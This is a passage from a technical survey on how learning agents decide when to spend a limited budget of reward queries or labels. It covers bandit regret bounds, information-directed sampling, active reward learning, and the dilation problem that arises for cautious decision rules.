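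The example with night-time messages has four combinations of time and action. After 1,000 messages, the allowance is 500 reviews, or roughly 125 per combination. The daytime combinations can use at most about 250, which leaves at least about 250 for the night. Regret in this example then grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The rule also limits the loss from rounds without a query. If the agent doesn't query, the interval must already be narrower than the threshold, so the action can be worse than the best one by at most about √(k/B(t)). Adding this up gives the same regret bound as for greedy querying, but it now holds even if an adversary adjusts the budget as the agent plays. For linear contextual bandits with d features, the bound is of order d(√T + Σ 1/√B(t)), and an adversary may choose the contexts as well. (When each observation instead has a price c, *Best-of-Both Worlds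 for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a main term of order (ckd)^(1/3)T^(2/3).)

For an MDP with S states, k actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the main terms of the regret bound are

√(SkH³T) + H · Σ √(Z/B(t)).

Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step whose average reward isn't zero, so it is at most SkH. Even at that maximum, one reward query per episode keeps the second term at the same order as the first, whereas an ordinary learner sees all H rewards. The agent needs fewer queries when Z is smaller. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps there are 600 combinations, and if Z is only 6, one query every 100 episodes is enough to keep the rate. However, the agent must know an upper limit on Z beforehand to set its threshold.

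Like other rules based on uncertainty alone, Confidence-Budget Matching doesn't account for the stakes. If phrases like A, B and C kept appearing, it would divide queries roughly equally among the three types, while the shadow-price rule would spend more on B. An equal split is sensible when the agent can't predict what it will face, but otherwise it wastes queries. Efroni and colleagues find that, for bandits and linear bandits, knowing the future budget doesn't improve the worst-case rate. They leave open what happens when unused queries expire, as a human reviewer's free hours do.

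### When one label scores many experts

A query is more useful if it reveals how several options would have done. In label-efficient prediction, N experts each make a forecast in every round. The agent decides whose forecast to follow and sees the true outcome only if it asks. One answer shows how well every expert did, including those whose forecasts the agent didn't follow.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for this problem. With m labels, the regret relative to the best expert is of order

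T·√(ln N / m).

With 10,000 rounds and 100 labels, the regret bound is about 1,520 for 10 experts and 2,630 for 1,000. This hundredfold increase in experts raises the bound by 73%, whereas the same increase in arms would raise it tenfold in a bandit, where each query covers only one arm. In an earlier version, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also showed that the average regret per round can approach zero even if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

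The standard method is to choose at random which rounds to ask about. With a budget of m labels over T rounds, the agent asks in each round with probability m/T, and counts each answer T/m times when it updates the experts' weights. This works against an adversary because the adversary can't predict which rounds the agent will check.

Agents can do better if the problem is easier than the worst case. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, replace the regret bound of T√(ln N/m) with √(Q·T·ln N/m), where Q measures how much the best expert's losses vary over time. In their example, both Q and m are about √T, and the bound falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T. However, the new bound has large constants. With two experts, it exceeds the trivial limit of T in this example until T reaches tens of millions.

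*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a forecaster that asks for more labels when the problem is harder. It predicts a binary sequence and asks often enough to keep the best worst-case regret guarantee, but it needs only about √T labels over T rounds if one expert is clearly better than the others on average. In a simulation with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster that saw every label, although it collected far fewer. It has no hard limit on queries, so on a difficult sequence it could use many more labels than a fixed budget would allow.

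A query can also improve the agent's decision in the round when it asks. In the content moderation example from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), a platform can ask a human reviewer for the best action on a post before it acts, but at most m times. If the platform gets feedback only in the rounds when it asks, its regret over T rounds is of order min{T/√m, T²/m²}. The table compares this with ordinary labels over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and the ln N factor.

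| Queries (m) | The answer comes after acting | The answer comes before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 464 | 464 | 464 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 16 |

The reviewer's 1,000 correct decisions change the rate at which regret grows. This is surprising, since they are spread over easy and hard rounds alike and would seem to lower regret by at most 1,000. It happens because regret compares the agent with the best single action, while the reviewer picks the best action for each post. If the best action often changes from post to post, the reviewer's decisions do much better than the single action and offset the agent's mistakes elsewhere. If it rarely changes, the agent has an easier problem and makes few mistakes. The result assumes that the reviewer is always right, and a platform would probably want a stricter standard than always hiding or always showing posts.

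### Consulting some of the experts

Sometimes the limit applies to each round, and the agent may consult only M of the N experts before it acts. It can't save consultations for later rounds, so it chooses whom to ask rather than when. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, give an algorithm with regret of order √((N/M)·T·ln N), so consulting four times as many experts in every round halves the regret bound. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* shows that this rate is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

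More advice is less useful if the agent sees only the result of its own action. Kale (2014), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studies experts who each recommend one of k arms, where the agent plays one arm and sees only that arm's loss. The regret is then of order

√(min{k, M}·N·T / M),

again up to logarithmic factors. As long as M is no larger than k, the M's cancel and the number of experts consulted makes no difference to the rate. With 10 arms, 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the expression is 1,000 whether the agent consults one expert or ten. It falls to 500 with 40 experts and 316 with all 100. A loss on one arm says something only about the experts who recommended that arm, and ten experts may recommend ten different arms.

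Kale's algorithm divides the experts into groups of M. In each round, the agent picks one group with a probability that depends on how well its members have done. The agent consults only that group and plays an arm that one of its members recommends, favoring experts with a better record.

### How many reward queries a good policy needs

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) separates learning how an MDP works from learning its rewards. The agent first explores without rewards and records the states and actions it encounters. It then chooses some of these for a human teacher to label as good or bad.

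To select them, the agent considers all the models of the teacher's answers that it can't yet tell apart. It picks the state and action on which two such models could disagree the most, adds it to the list, and repeats. The calculation depends on which questions are on the list but not on the answers, so the teacher can receive all the questions in one batch. The number of queries is at most of order

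H·D²/Δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per episode, D measures the complexity of the possible models of the teacher's answers, and Δ is the teacher's margin over guessing. A teacher who is always right with at least 80% probability has a margin of 0.3. If that probability drops to 55%, the margin is 0.05 and the limit is 36 times as high.

The limit on questions doesn't depend on ε, the tolerated shortfall from the optimal return, whereas ordinary methods need a number of reward observations that grows as 1/ε². Every reward is either 0 or 1 and the teacher is reliably better than chance, so a finite number of answers determines every reward in the recorded data exactly. After that, only more exploration can improve the policy.

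In a small simulation, the agent needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the optimum, compared with about 200 when it didn't choose its queries actively. To come within 0.01, it needed about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment. Greater accuracy therefore took more queries in practice, and the theory only guarantees that this increase eventually stops. Kong and Yang's method also selects questions only by how uncertain the reward is, so in Late Fork it would ask about the unavoidable states.

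Later work has mostly moved to preference queries, in which a person compares two sequences of behavior. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also separates exploration from asking, and the number of comparisons its method needs depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the environment. That number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated shortfall, so halving ε quadruples the comparisons. The rewards here are weighted sums of features, so the difference between two options can be arbitrarily small, and a finite number of answers can't determine which is better in every case.

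These methods are relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on people's judgments. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) explains why human judgments can be a small part of the data. The agent needs them only to estimate the reward, and can reuse that estimate through many rounds of policy updates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) reports the number of queries and the regret separately instead of combining them by penalizing each query, so the user must decide how much extra regret to accept for each query saved. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) proves a near-optimal tradeoff between regret and the number of queries.

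### Teachers with a limited amount of advice

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) studies limited help from the teacher's side. The teacher is an agent that has already mastered a task and watches a student learn it. It may tell the student what to do at most n times. The paper compares four ways of deciding when to give this advice.

Early advising gives it in the first n states, when the student knows least. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters, which the teacher measures by

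I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

the difference between the long-run returns of the best and worst actions in state s. The teacher gives advice only if I(s) reaches a threshold. Mistake correcting adds the condition that the student must be about to choose a different action from the teacher's. It requires the student to announce each action in advance, so Torrey and Taylor treat it mainly as an upper limit on what a teacher could achieve. Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess, based on the student's recent behavior.

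Torrey and Taylor tested the rules on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on Pac-Man. The effect of the same amount of advice depended on when the teacher gave it. Teachers could also help students that used a different learning method or perceived the game differently. In Mountain Car, the teacher correctly guessed which of three actions the student would take next only about half the time, partly because the student's behavior kept changing as it learned.

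Importance measures the stakes and can overstate the value of advice. If one of four moves in Pac-Man is fatal and the other three are equally good, I(s) is large, but a student that already avoids the fatal move gains nothing from the advice. Mistake correcting comes closer to the value of information because it gives advice only where the advice changes the student's action.

Choosing the threshold also requires guessing how many important states are still to come. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the teacher learns this from experience. Its state includes the number of pieces of advice it has left, and its actions include withholding advice. Such a teacher can learn how much it loses by having one fewer piece of advice to give, which is the shadow price.

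If a human teacher has to watch every move to decide when to give advice, giving it rarely saves little effort. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* therefore also accounts for the teacher's attention, and proposes that the student and teacher jointly decide when advice is needed. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) distinguishes this from methods where only the teacher or only the student decides. The student has more information than the teacher about its own uncertainty, but usually less about the consequences of a mistake.

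Students can also reuse advice they have already received. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) describes methods in which the student imitates earlier advice so that it doesn't ask about the same state twice. Zhu, Cai and colleagues point out in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (2020) that in a noisy environment, a student may need to perform an advised action more than once to learn its value. Their student chooses between exploring, asking and repeating earlier advice, and it learned significantly better than students that couldn't reuse advice.

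## How does information-directed sampling trade regret for information?

Information-directed sampling compares the reward an action gives up with how much the action reduces the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. Confidence-Budget Matching and similar rules instead track the agent's uncertainty about each action's reward. Russo and Van Roy (2014) proposed information-directed sampling in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* for problems where one action can reveal something about others.

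### Entropy and the information ratio

Entropy measures how unsure an agent is about which of several possibilities is true. If α(a) is its probability that action a is the best, the entropy is

H = −Σ α(a) ln α(a), summed over all actions.

The entropy is zero when the agent is certain which action is best and largest when all actions are equally likely to be best. In the earlier example with three arms, the probabilities were 0.82, about 0 and 0.18, so the entropy is 0.47 nats. With equal probabilities it would be 1.10 nats.

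The mutual information between an observation and the best action is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce this entropy. Suppose the moderation software gives even odds that a new phrase is an insult, and a moderator errs one time in five. Her verdict moves the software's belief to 80% or 20%. Either way the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, so the mutual information is 0.19 nats. In the earlier case B, such a verdict had value only together with a second one, but its mutual information is positive even on its own.

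Let π be a set of probabilities with which the agent might choose its next action. Let Δ(π) be the expected regret in this round and g(π) the expected information about the best action. The information ratio is

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π),

and the agent uses the π that makes it smallest. In each round it takes these steps:

1. From its current beliefs, it calculates each action's expected regret and expected information gain.
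2. For every pair of actions, it finds the mixture with the lowest ratio.
3. It takes the pair with the lowest ratio overall and draws one of the two actions at random, with the probabilities from step 2.
4. It observes the outcome and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Russo and Van Roy prove that some mixture of at most two actions always minimises the ratio, so the agent only needs to consider pairs. If the quantities in the first step are too hard to calculate exactly, the agent can estimate them from random draws from its posterior belief.

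### The regret bound

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Ψ. Then the expected regret in round t is at most √(Ψ·g_t), where g_t is the information the agent expects to gain in that round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √g_t over T rounds is at most the square root of T times the sum of g_t. The agent can't expect to gain more information in total than the entropy H it started with, so

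expected regret ≤ √(Ψ · T · Σ g_t) ≤ √(ΨHT).

H is the amount the agent has to learn, and Ψ limits the squared regret it pays per nat.

If rewards vary by at most 1, the information ratio Ψ is at most K/2 for K actions. It is at most 1/2 with full feedback, where every outcome reveals what all the actions would have earned. If rewards are weighted sums of d features, it is at most d/2, regardless of the number of actions. For ten unrelated actions, all equally likely to be best, the regret bound over 1,000 rounds is 107, or 34 with full feedback.

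Thompson sampling has the same bounds, because Russo and Van Roy derive them by bounding its information ratio, which is never lower than that of information-directed sampling. The bounds alone are therefore no reason to prefer information-directed sampling. In a simulation with ten success-or-failure arms and 1,000 rounds, information-directed sampling had an average regret of 18.0, compared with 130.7 for a standard optimistic rule. Thompson sampling and a Bayesian form of optimism came closest to information-directed sampling. The knowledge gradient had a regret below 0.7 in its best tenth of runs and above 159 in its worst tenth, because it explored so little that its regret depended heavily on which arm it settled on.

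### Actions that inform but are never best

Russo and Van Roy's clearest example has K ordinary actions, numbered 1 to K. One of them gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action. This reward is at most 1/2, so action 0 is never the best choice, but trying it once reveals θ.

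Neither an optimistic agent nor Thompson sampling ever plays action 0. The optimistic agent skips it because another action could give a higher reward, and Thompson sampling skips it because it is not the best action under any hypothesis. Both try the ordinary actions one at a time, so with 100 of them they fail an average of 49.5 times before finding the good one.

Information-directed sampling plays action 0 first. An ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields 0.056 nats, so its ratio is about 17.5. Action 0 has almost the same expected regret, 0.97, but yields all 4.6 nats, so its ratio is about 0.2. The agent incurs a regret of about 1 from that one play, then plays the good action forever.

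In another example, exactly one of d features produces reward, and the agent may test many features together. With 1,024 features, Thompson sampling tests one at a time and may need about a thousand tests. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining candidates each time and needs ten tests. If the agent also has a safe option with a reward of 1/2, the knowledge gradient also tests one feature at a time, because only a test of a single feature could immediately reveal something better than the safe option.

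Paying to see a reward also gives information but is never the best action, so optimism and Thompson sampling never paid to see one in the earlier examples. Kirschner and colleagues likewise note that neither method is sufficient for every partial-monitoring game.

The ratio counts only information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy illustrate why with a shop that can display any number of products to a customer, who then picks her favourite. Displaying everything is always best. An agent that valued information about her whole ranking would remove her favourite to learn her second choice, then remove that too, incurring regret each time. Likewise, the unavoidable rewards in Late Fork count as information only if they reveal something about the fork.

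### How often to pay for a query

Suppose that acting on the agent's best guess has an expected regret of a and teaches nothing. The same action with a query has an expected regret of a + c and yields I nats. (This is an illustration, with the answer arriving too late to improve the present action.) If the agent queries with probability q, the ratio is

(a + qc)² / (qI) = (a²/q + 2ac + c²q) / I.

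Setting the derivative to zero gives a²/q² = c², so

q = min(1, a/c).

With a = 0.5 and c = 2, the agent asks a quarter of the time. As it grows more confident, a falls and it asks proportionally less often. Doubling the price halves the frequency, except when the price is so low that the agent always asks. Whenever a is below c, the agent's expected spending on queries, qc, equals a, the amount it expects to lose by not having the answers.

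Without the square, the ratio would be (a/q + c)/I, which is always lowest at q = 1, so the agent would keep asking even when it had almost nothing left to learn.

The best q does not depend on I because only querying yields information, so a more informative answer lowers the ratio by the same factor for every q. If acting without a query also yielded some information, I₀, the best q would be a/c − 2I₀/I, or zero if that is negative. With a = 0.5, c = 2 and I₀ a tenth of I, the agent would ask 5% of the time instead of 25%.

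The formula also omits the horizon. Suppose one answer would settle the question, with a = 0.02 and c = 2. The agent then asks with probability 1% per round. If 10,000 rounds remain, it should ask at once, for a total loss of 2.02, but it waits 100 rounds on average and loses about 4. If ten rounds remain, it should never ask, for a total loss of 0.2, but its occasional queries raise the expected loss to 0.38. When a single answer is conclusive, the agent never loses more than twice as much as one that knows the horizon and plans for it.

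The formula also applies to ordinary exploration. Suppose a known arm succeeds half the time, and an uncertain arm succeeds three times in four with probability 0.2 and otherwise one time in four. The known arm has an expected regret of 0.05, and playing it gives no information. The uncertain arm has an expected regret of 0.2, which is 0.15 more, so the agent plays it with probability 0.05/0.15, or a third of the time. The knowledge gradient is again zero for the uncertain arm, so an agent that relies on this measure never plays that arm and gives up 500 successes on average over 10,000 rounds.

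Random choice is necessary in this example. A deterministic rule that depends only on the agent's beliefs would repeat the known arm forever after choosing it once, since pulling that arm would never change those beliefs. Russo and Van Roy show that for every such rule, there is a prior under which regret grows in proportion to T.

### Games where learning is slower

The original rule needs a prior belief. Kirschner and colleagues adapt it to linear partial monitoring by using plausible ranges instead. They replace an action's expected regret with the largest regret it could plausibly have, and they measure information by how much an observation would shrink the region of plausible parameter values. The resulting algorithm has nothing to tune, and its estimated regret in any round is at most twice that of the action with the lowest estimate. The query example reaches this limit when q = a/c,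 because then a + qc = 2a.

This version measures information about all the unknown parameters, so it could give credit for information that is irrelevant to the choice of action. Kirschner and colleagues discuss alternative measures, and two of these researchers had found earlier that the choice of measure can make a large difference in practice.

The regret bound above required a fixed limit on the ratio, which the hard games do not have. In the query example, the lowest ratio is 4ac/I when a is below c. Kirschner and colleagues prove that in globally observable games, the information gained from the most informative action is at least a fixed fraction of the square of the greedy action's estimated regret. If the same holds in the query example, I is at least a²/k for some constant k, and the ratio is at most 4kc/a. This limit rises as the agent becomes more confident and a shrinks, because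 resolving a small remaining doubt incurs a lot of regret.

Their proof handles this by setting a cutoff η. Rounds with an expected regret below η add at most ηT. In the query example, expected regret per round is 2a, so in all other rounds the ratio is at most 8kc/η, and by the same argument as before they add at most √(8kcHT/η), where H is the total information to gain. The two amounts are equal at η = 2(kcH/T)^(1/3), and their sum is then

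4(kcH)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

This bound depends on price and horizon in the same way as the bound for Fixed-N, but the agent doesn't need to know the horizon or decide in advance how many labels to buy.

Lattimore and György (2020), in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, generalise the ratio by raising regret to a power λ instead of squaring it. If this new ratio never exceeds Ψ, regret is at most

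(ΨH)^(1/λ) · T^(1 − 1/λ).

This is the original bound when λ = 2, and it grows as T^(2/3) when λ = 3, which matches the rate in the hard games. Their version also allows measures of uncertainty other than entropy, and they show that mirror descent, a different type of algorithm, achieves the same bounds against an adversary.

Lattimore and György prove that in a hard game the ordinary squared rule has nearly the same bound as minimising the cubed ratio, less than one and a half times as high for λ = 3. An agent can therefore use the squared rule without knowing which sort of game it is in. In the query example, an agent minimising the cubed ratio would ask with probability a/(2c), half as often as under the squared rule. Since this changes the guarantee so little, the result also suggests that a/c is only a rough guide. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) studies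 the ratio for a fixed problem over a long horizon, where the benchmark is the best possible allocation of plays among the inferior actions.

### Which question to ask

An agent in a larger environment may have thousands of possible questions about rewards. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that acting in the environment takes the agent few resources but that each query to an expert takes many. In their example, a robot has only four moves to collect food for a person and doesn't know how much she likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Both of the possible best routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask about only two of the four foods, the apple and the corn.

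To find such questions, the agent first draws several reward functions from its beliefs and trains a policy for each. These are its plausibly optimal policies. It picks the two whose difference in return it is least sure of, π₁ and π₂, and then asks the question whose answer carries the most information about

G(π₁) − G(π₂),

where G is a policy's expected return. Each state's reward contributes to this difference in proportion to how much more often one policy visits the state than the other. A state that both visit equally often, such as the one with the cherry, contributes nothing.

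Lindner and colleagues considered maximising information about which policy is optimal, as information-directed sampling does with actions. They rejected this partly because a distribution over all policies is too large to compute. They also argued that identifying the optimal policy matters little if the plausible candidates have similar returns.

The experiments used simulated experts. In two of the tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the expert rated short clips of its behaviour. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 queries. An "update" means recomputing the plausible policies.

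| Method of choosing queries | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Highest expected improvement in reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

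Choosing queries to learn about the whole reward function worked no better than choosing them at random. The new method first asked about clips near the starting point and moved on as its policy improved, while the others spread their queries along the whole corridor. Its policy was much better, though its model of the reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

The gains elsewhere were less consistent. In small grid worlds, the method found better policies than other methods did with the same number of queries, but in a simple driving simulator it was only slightly better than seeking information about the reward. On eight standard robot-movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons between clips, it learned faster on average, did clearly better on some tasks and worse than random queries on a few. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation was due to which clips were available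 for queries.

The method's main drawback is its computation time. With 20 updates, a corridor run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. The extra computation is worthwhile if an expert's time is expensive. The method also selects only the next question, so the experimenter still has to decide when to stop asking. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward model built to find a good policy in one environment may not transfer well to another.

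### An expert's outcome or one's own

Sometimes an agent can see an expert's results but not the expert's actions. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a bandit agent that learns alongside an expert who always plays the best arm. In each round, the agent can update its beliefs on either its own action and outcome or the expert's outcome, but not both. It receives its own reward either way, so the choice has no immediate effect on regret. The agent therefore uses whichever source gives it more information about the best action.

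If the agent instead receives a set of expert outcomes D before it starts, the bound for Thompson sampling becomes

C · √(T · (H − I(A*; D))),

where C depends on the problem and I(A*; D) is the mutual information between the best action A* and the data. Every nat from the expert is one less for the agent to learn.

An expert's outcomes can also be useless. Suppose a website's operator knows that the best banner gets clicks from 10% of visitors but doesn't know which banner that is. Seeing only that an expert gets clicks from 10% of visitors doesn't help the operator identify it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call such problems symmetric. In their simulations, with 500 possible bandits of 50 arms each, agents that learned only from the expert in a symmetric problem never improved. Agents that compared the expert's outcomes with their own data used their own data and learned normally.

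When the possible bandits differed at random, choosing between the sources reduced the average regret per round by 12% and 8% after 2,000 rounds, relative to agents that used only one source. Jarne Ornia and colleagues designed a third set of bandits in which the best arm always produced the same outcome, so that an expert's outcome would almost identify the true bandit. There the agents had 99% less regret after 500 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. The reductions of 12% and 8% are probably a better guide to less favourable problems.

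These results assume a competent expert. In another test, the expert chose at random half the time. An agent that still trusted the expert completely had persistently high regret, while one that also estimated the expert's policy learned to rely on its own experience. An adversarial expert can do more harm by making a trusting agent confident in the wrong action. The proposed safeguard assumes that the expert's policy stays fixed and that the expert can choose which real arm outcomes come from but can't invent them.

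### Bits and units of return

Information about the best action is not worth a fixed amount of return, which is a serious objection to all these measures. A perfectly reliable verdict on the new phrase would carry 0.69 nats in each of cases A, B and C, but it was worth 2 in A, 10 in B and 0.5 in C.

The numerator of the information ratio partly addresses this. In the query example, a is the expected gain per round from learning the best action, which is the EVPI of a single round. When more is at stake, a is higher and the agent asks more often. The information gain I drops out, so the agent never has to convert nats into return.

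The objection is more damaging when the agent must choose between questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software must decide whether to show or hide a type of message. Each option is equally likely to be right, and the wrong one loses 10 per round. The software must also pick one of 1,024 wordings for a notice to users, exactly one of which earns 0.01 more than the others. Answering the first question gives one bit (0.69 nats) and is worth 5 per round. Answering the second gives ten bits and is worth about 0.01 per round. If asking either question reduces reward by 1, information-directed sampling asks about the wording first, because it gets ten times as much information for the same regret. If there were twenty such details, it would ask about all of them first, losing about 5 in each of those rounds.

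Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, reply by changing what the agent tries to learn. It looks for a target action that is nearly as good as the best one but easier to identify. The target minimises

bits needed to identify it + β · E[(μ* − μ_target)²],

where μ* and μ_target are the average rewards of the best action and the target, and β is the weight on lost reward. This is a form of rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to study how far they can compress a signal without distorting it too much.

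In the example with β = 1, finding the right wording would add ten bits to the first term and take only about 0.0001 off the second, so the target leaves out the wording. Guessing whether to show or hide the messages would take one bit off the first term but add 50 to the second, so the target includes that decision, which is now all the agent seeks to learn.

*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the two extremes of permitted distortion when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the designer permits no distortion, the regret bound is the same as for learning the best action, up to a constant. If the designer permits a distortion of 1, any action is acceptable, so the agent needs no information, but the bound guarantees nothing about regret.

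The reply works only because the designer supplies β or a limit on distortion. Either one sets an exchange rate between bits and squared return. A value-of-information calculation would derive that rate from the horizon and the cost of a query, but the formula does not. Russo and Van Roy's easier-to-compute variant of their rule partly avoids the conversion. It replaces mutual information with the variance in an action's expected reward across hypotheses about which action is best. This variance is already in squared units of return, but the variant is meant for problems where the agent sees the rewards of its actions, and a query's answer may give another kind of information.

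Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm also chooses actions as Thompson sampling does. It plays each action with the probability that the action is the target, so it never gives up reward to ask either. To make it ask, a designer would have to replace information about the best action in the information ratio with information about the target.

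## Does a cautious agent still gain from asking?

A cautious agent's gain from an answer depends on what the agent is trying to avoid. A maximin agent compares actions by their worst plausible return to avoid low returns, while a minimax-regret agent compares them by their worst plausible regret to avoid large missed opportunities. The two rules disagree in case A of the earlier example, where showing the new phrase returns 20 if the phrase is harmless and −4 if it is an insult.

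| Action | Return if harmless | Return if an insult | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 20 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Maximin hides the phrase and minimax regret shows it. Neither rule considers how likely the phrase is to be harmless.

Suppose a moderator who is always right charges c for a verdict. Software that asks gets a return of 20 − c or −c. Hiding returns 0, which is better than −c, so maximin software won't ask, however small c is. This holds even in case B, where the answer was worth 10 to software that gave even odds. Minimax-regret software has a regret of c if it asks, whatever the verdict, so it asks if c is below 4 in case A, 20 in case B and 1 in case C. Each limit is twice the value of the answer at even odds.

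The limits fall slightly if the software can randomise. In case A, showing the phrase with probability 5/6 has an expected regret of 3.3 whether the phrase is harmless or not. This is also the highest value an answer could have in case A, as found earlier. The EVPI for a given prior is the expected regret of the best action under that prior. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest worst-case regret a randomising agent can achieve equals the highest EVPI under any prior, so the two figures match. The exact truth is therefore worth as much to a minimax-regret agent as to the Bayesian agent with the most to gain from it.

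A maximin agent will give up some return for an answer when every action could turn out badly. If hiding a harmless phrase lost 5, perhaps because people use it to warn each other of danger, the agent would show the phrase and risk losing 4 if it was harmful. Knowing whether the phrase was harmful would raise its worst return to 0, so it would give up as much as 4 to find out.

Minimax regret also has a drawback, because adding an action that the agent doesn't take can change which action it does take. Suppose the software in case A could also suspend the sender, which returns 30 if the phrase is an insult and −50 if it is harmless. The worst regret is now 34 for showing, 30 for hiding and 70 for suspending. The software therefore switches from showing the phrase to hiding it, even though it has no new information about the phrase and doesn't suspend the sender.

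### When free information does harm

Learning the exact truth can't lower a maximin agent's worst return, but partial information can. Good's theorem, that free information never has a negative expected value, applies to an agent that assigns one probability to each event. A maximin agent is more cautious. It uses a set of probabilities and judges each action by its lowest expected return across the set.

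Suppose such an agent can bet on a fair coin. The bet pays 1.2 on heads and costs 1 on tails, so it is worth 0.1 and the agent accepts. Before it bets, somebody offers to tell it whether "heads" and an unrelated event E agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. The agent knows nothing about E, so its probability q for E could be anything from 0 to 1. The two agree with probability

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

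whatever q is. If they agree, the probability of heads becomes 0.5q/0.5 = q. If they disagree, it becomes 1 − q. Either way it could now be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst expected return from the bet is −1 and the agent refuses. It was certain to refuse as soon as it listened, and free information has cost it 0.1.

An agent with a single value of q would not have this problem. If it were sure of E, the news would reveal how the coin landed and be worth 0.5. If it thought E had a 50% chance, the news would be worth nothing. The set of probabilities doesn't have to be very wide to cause the problem. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is at least 45.5%, so an agent that puts E between 40% and 60% also refuses the bet whatever it hears.

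This widening of the range after every possible result is called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). They pointed out its conflict with Good's result in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994). In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld returned to the question of when an agent would pay to remain uninformed.

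Moderation software could have the same problem. In case A, showing a phrase that has a known 50% probability of being harmless has an expected return of 8. Suppose the moderator says only whether the phrase is of the same kind as another, unrelated phrase about which the software knows nothing. Maximin software then hides the phrase after either reply, and gives up the expected return of 8.

A minimax-regret agent would still take the coin bet after the news, because it could lose 1 by accepting but miss a gain of 1.2 by refusing. Its choice depends on the numbers, though. If it puts the probability of E between 40% and 100% and learns that exactly one of heads and E is true, its probability of heads lies between 0 and 60%, and it refuses too.

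### Is the refusal a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, count this behaviour against the theories that permit it. Those theories were developed to explain Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of balls than on one with an unknown mix. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd.

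An agent can avoid the loss by choosing a plan before it hears the news and then keeping to it. Taking the bet whatever the news has an expected return of 0.1 for every q, while taking it only if heads and E agree could have an expected return as low as −0.5. An agent that applies maximin to whole plans therefore takes the bet whatever the news. Free information can't hurt this agent, because ignoring the information is always one of its plans. But once it has heard the news, it has to take a bet that it would reject if it applied maximin to its current beliefs. An agent that can't commit to a plan, and foresees that it will refuse the bet after hearing the news, does better not to hear it.

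Other proposals change how the agent updates its beliefs. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict. In the coin example, ignoring the news keeps the probability of heads at 50%. But the agent can't ignore everything. If it knew that E had a probability of at least 80%, betting only after hearing "agree" would have an expected return of at least 0.38, far more than 0.1. Another rule discards the values of q that made the news unlikely, but here every q gave the news the same probability, so the rule discards nothing.

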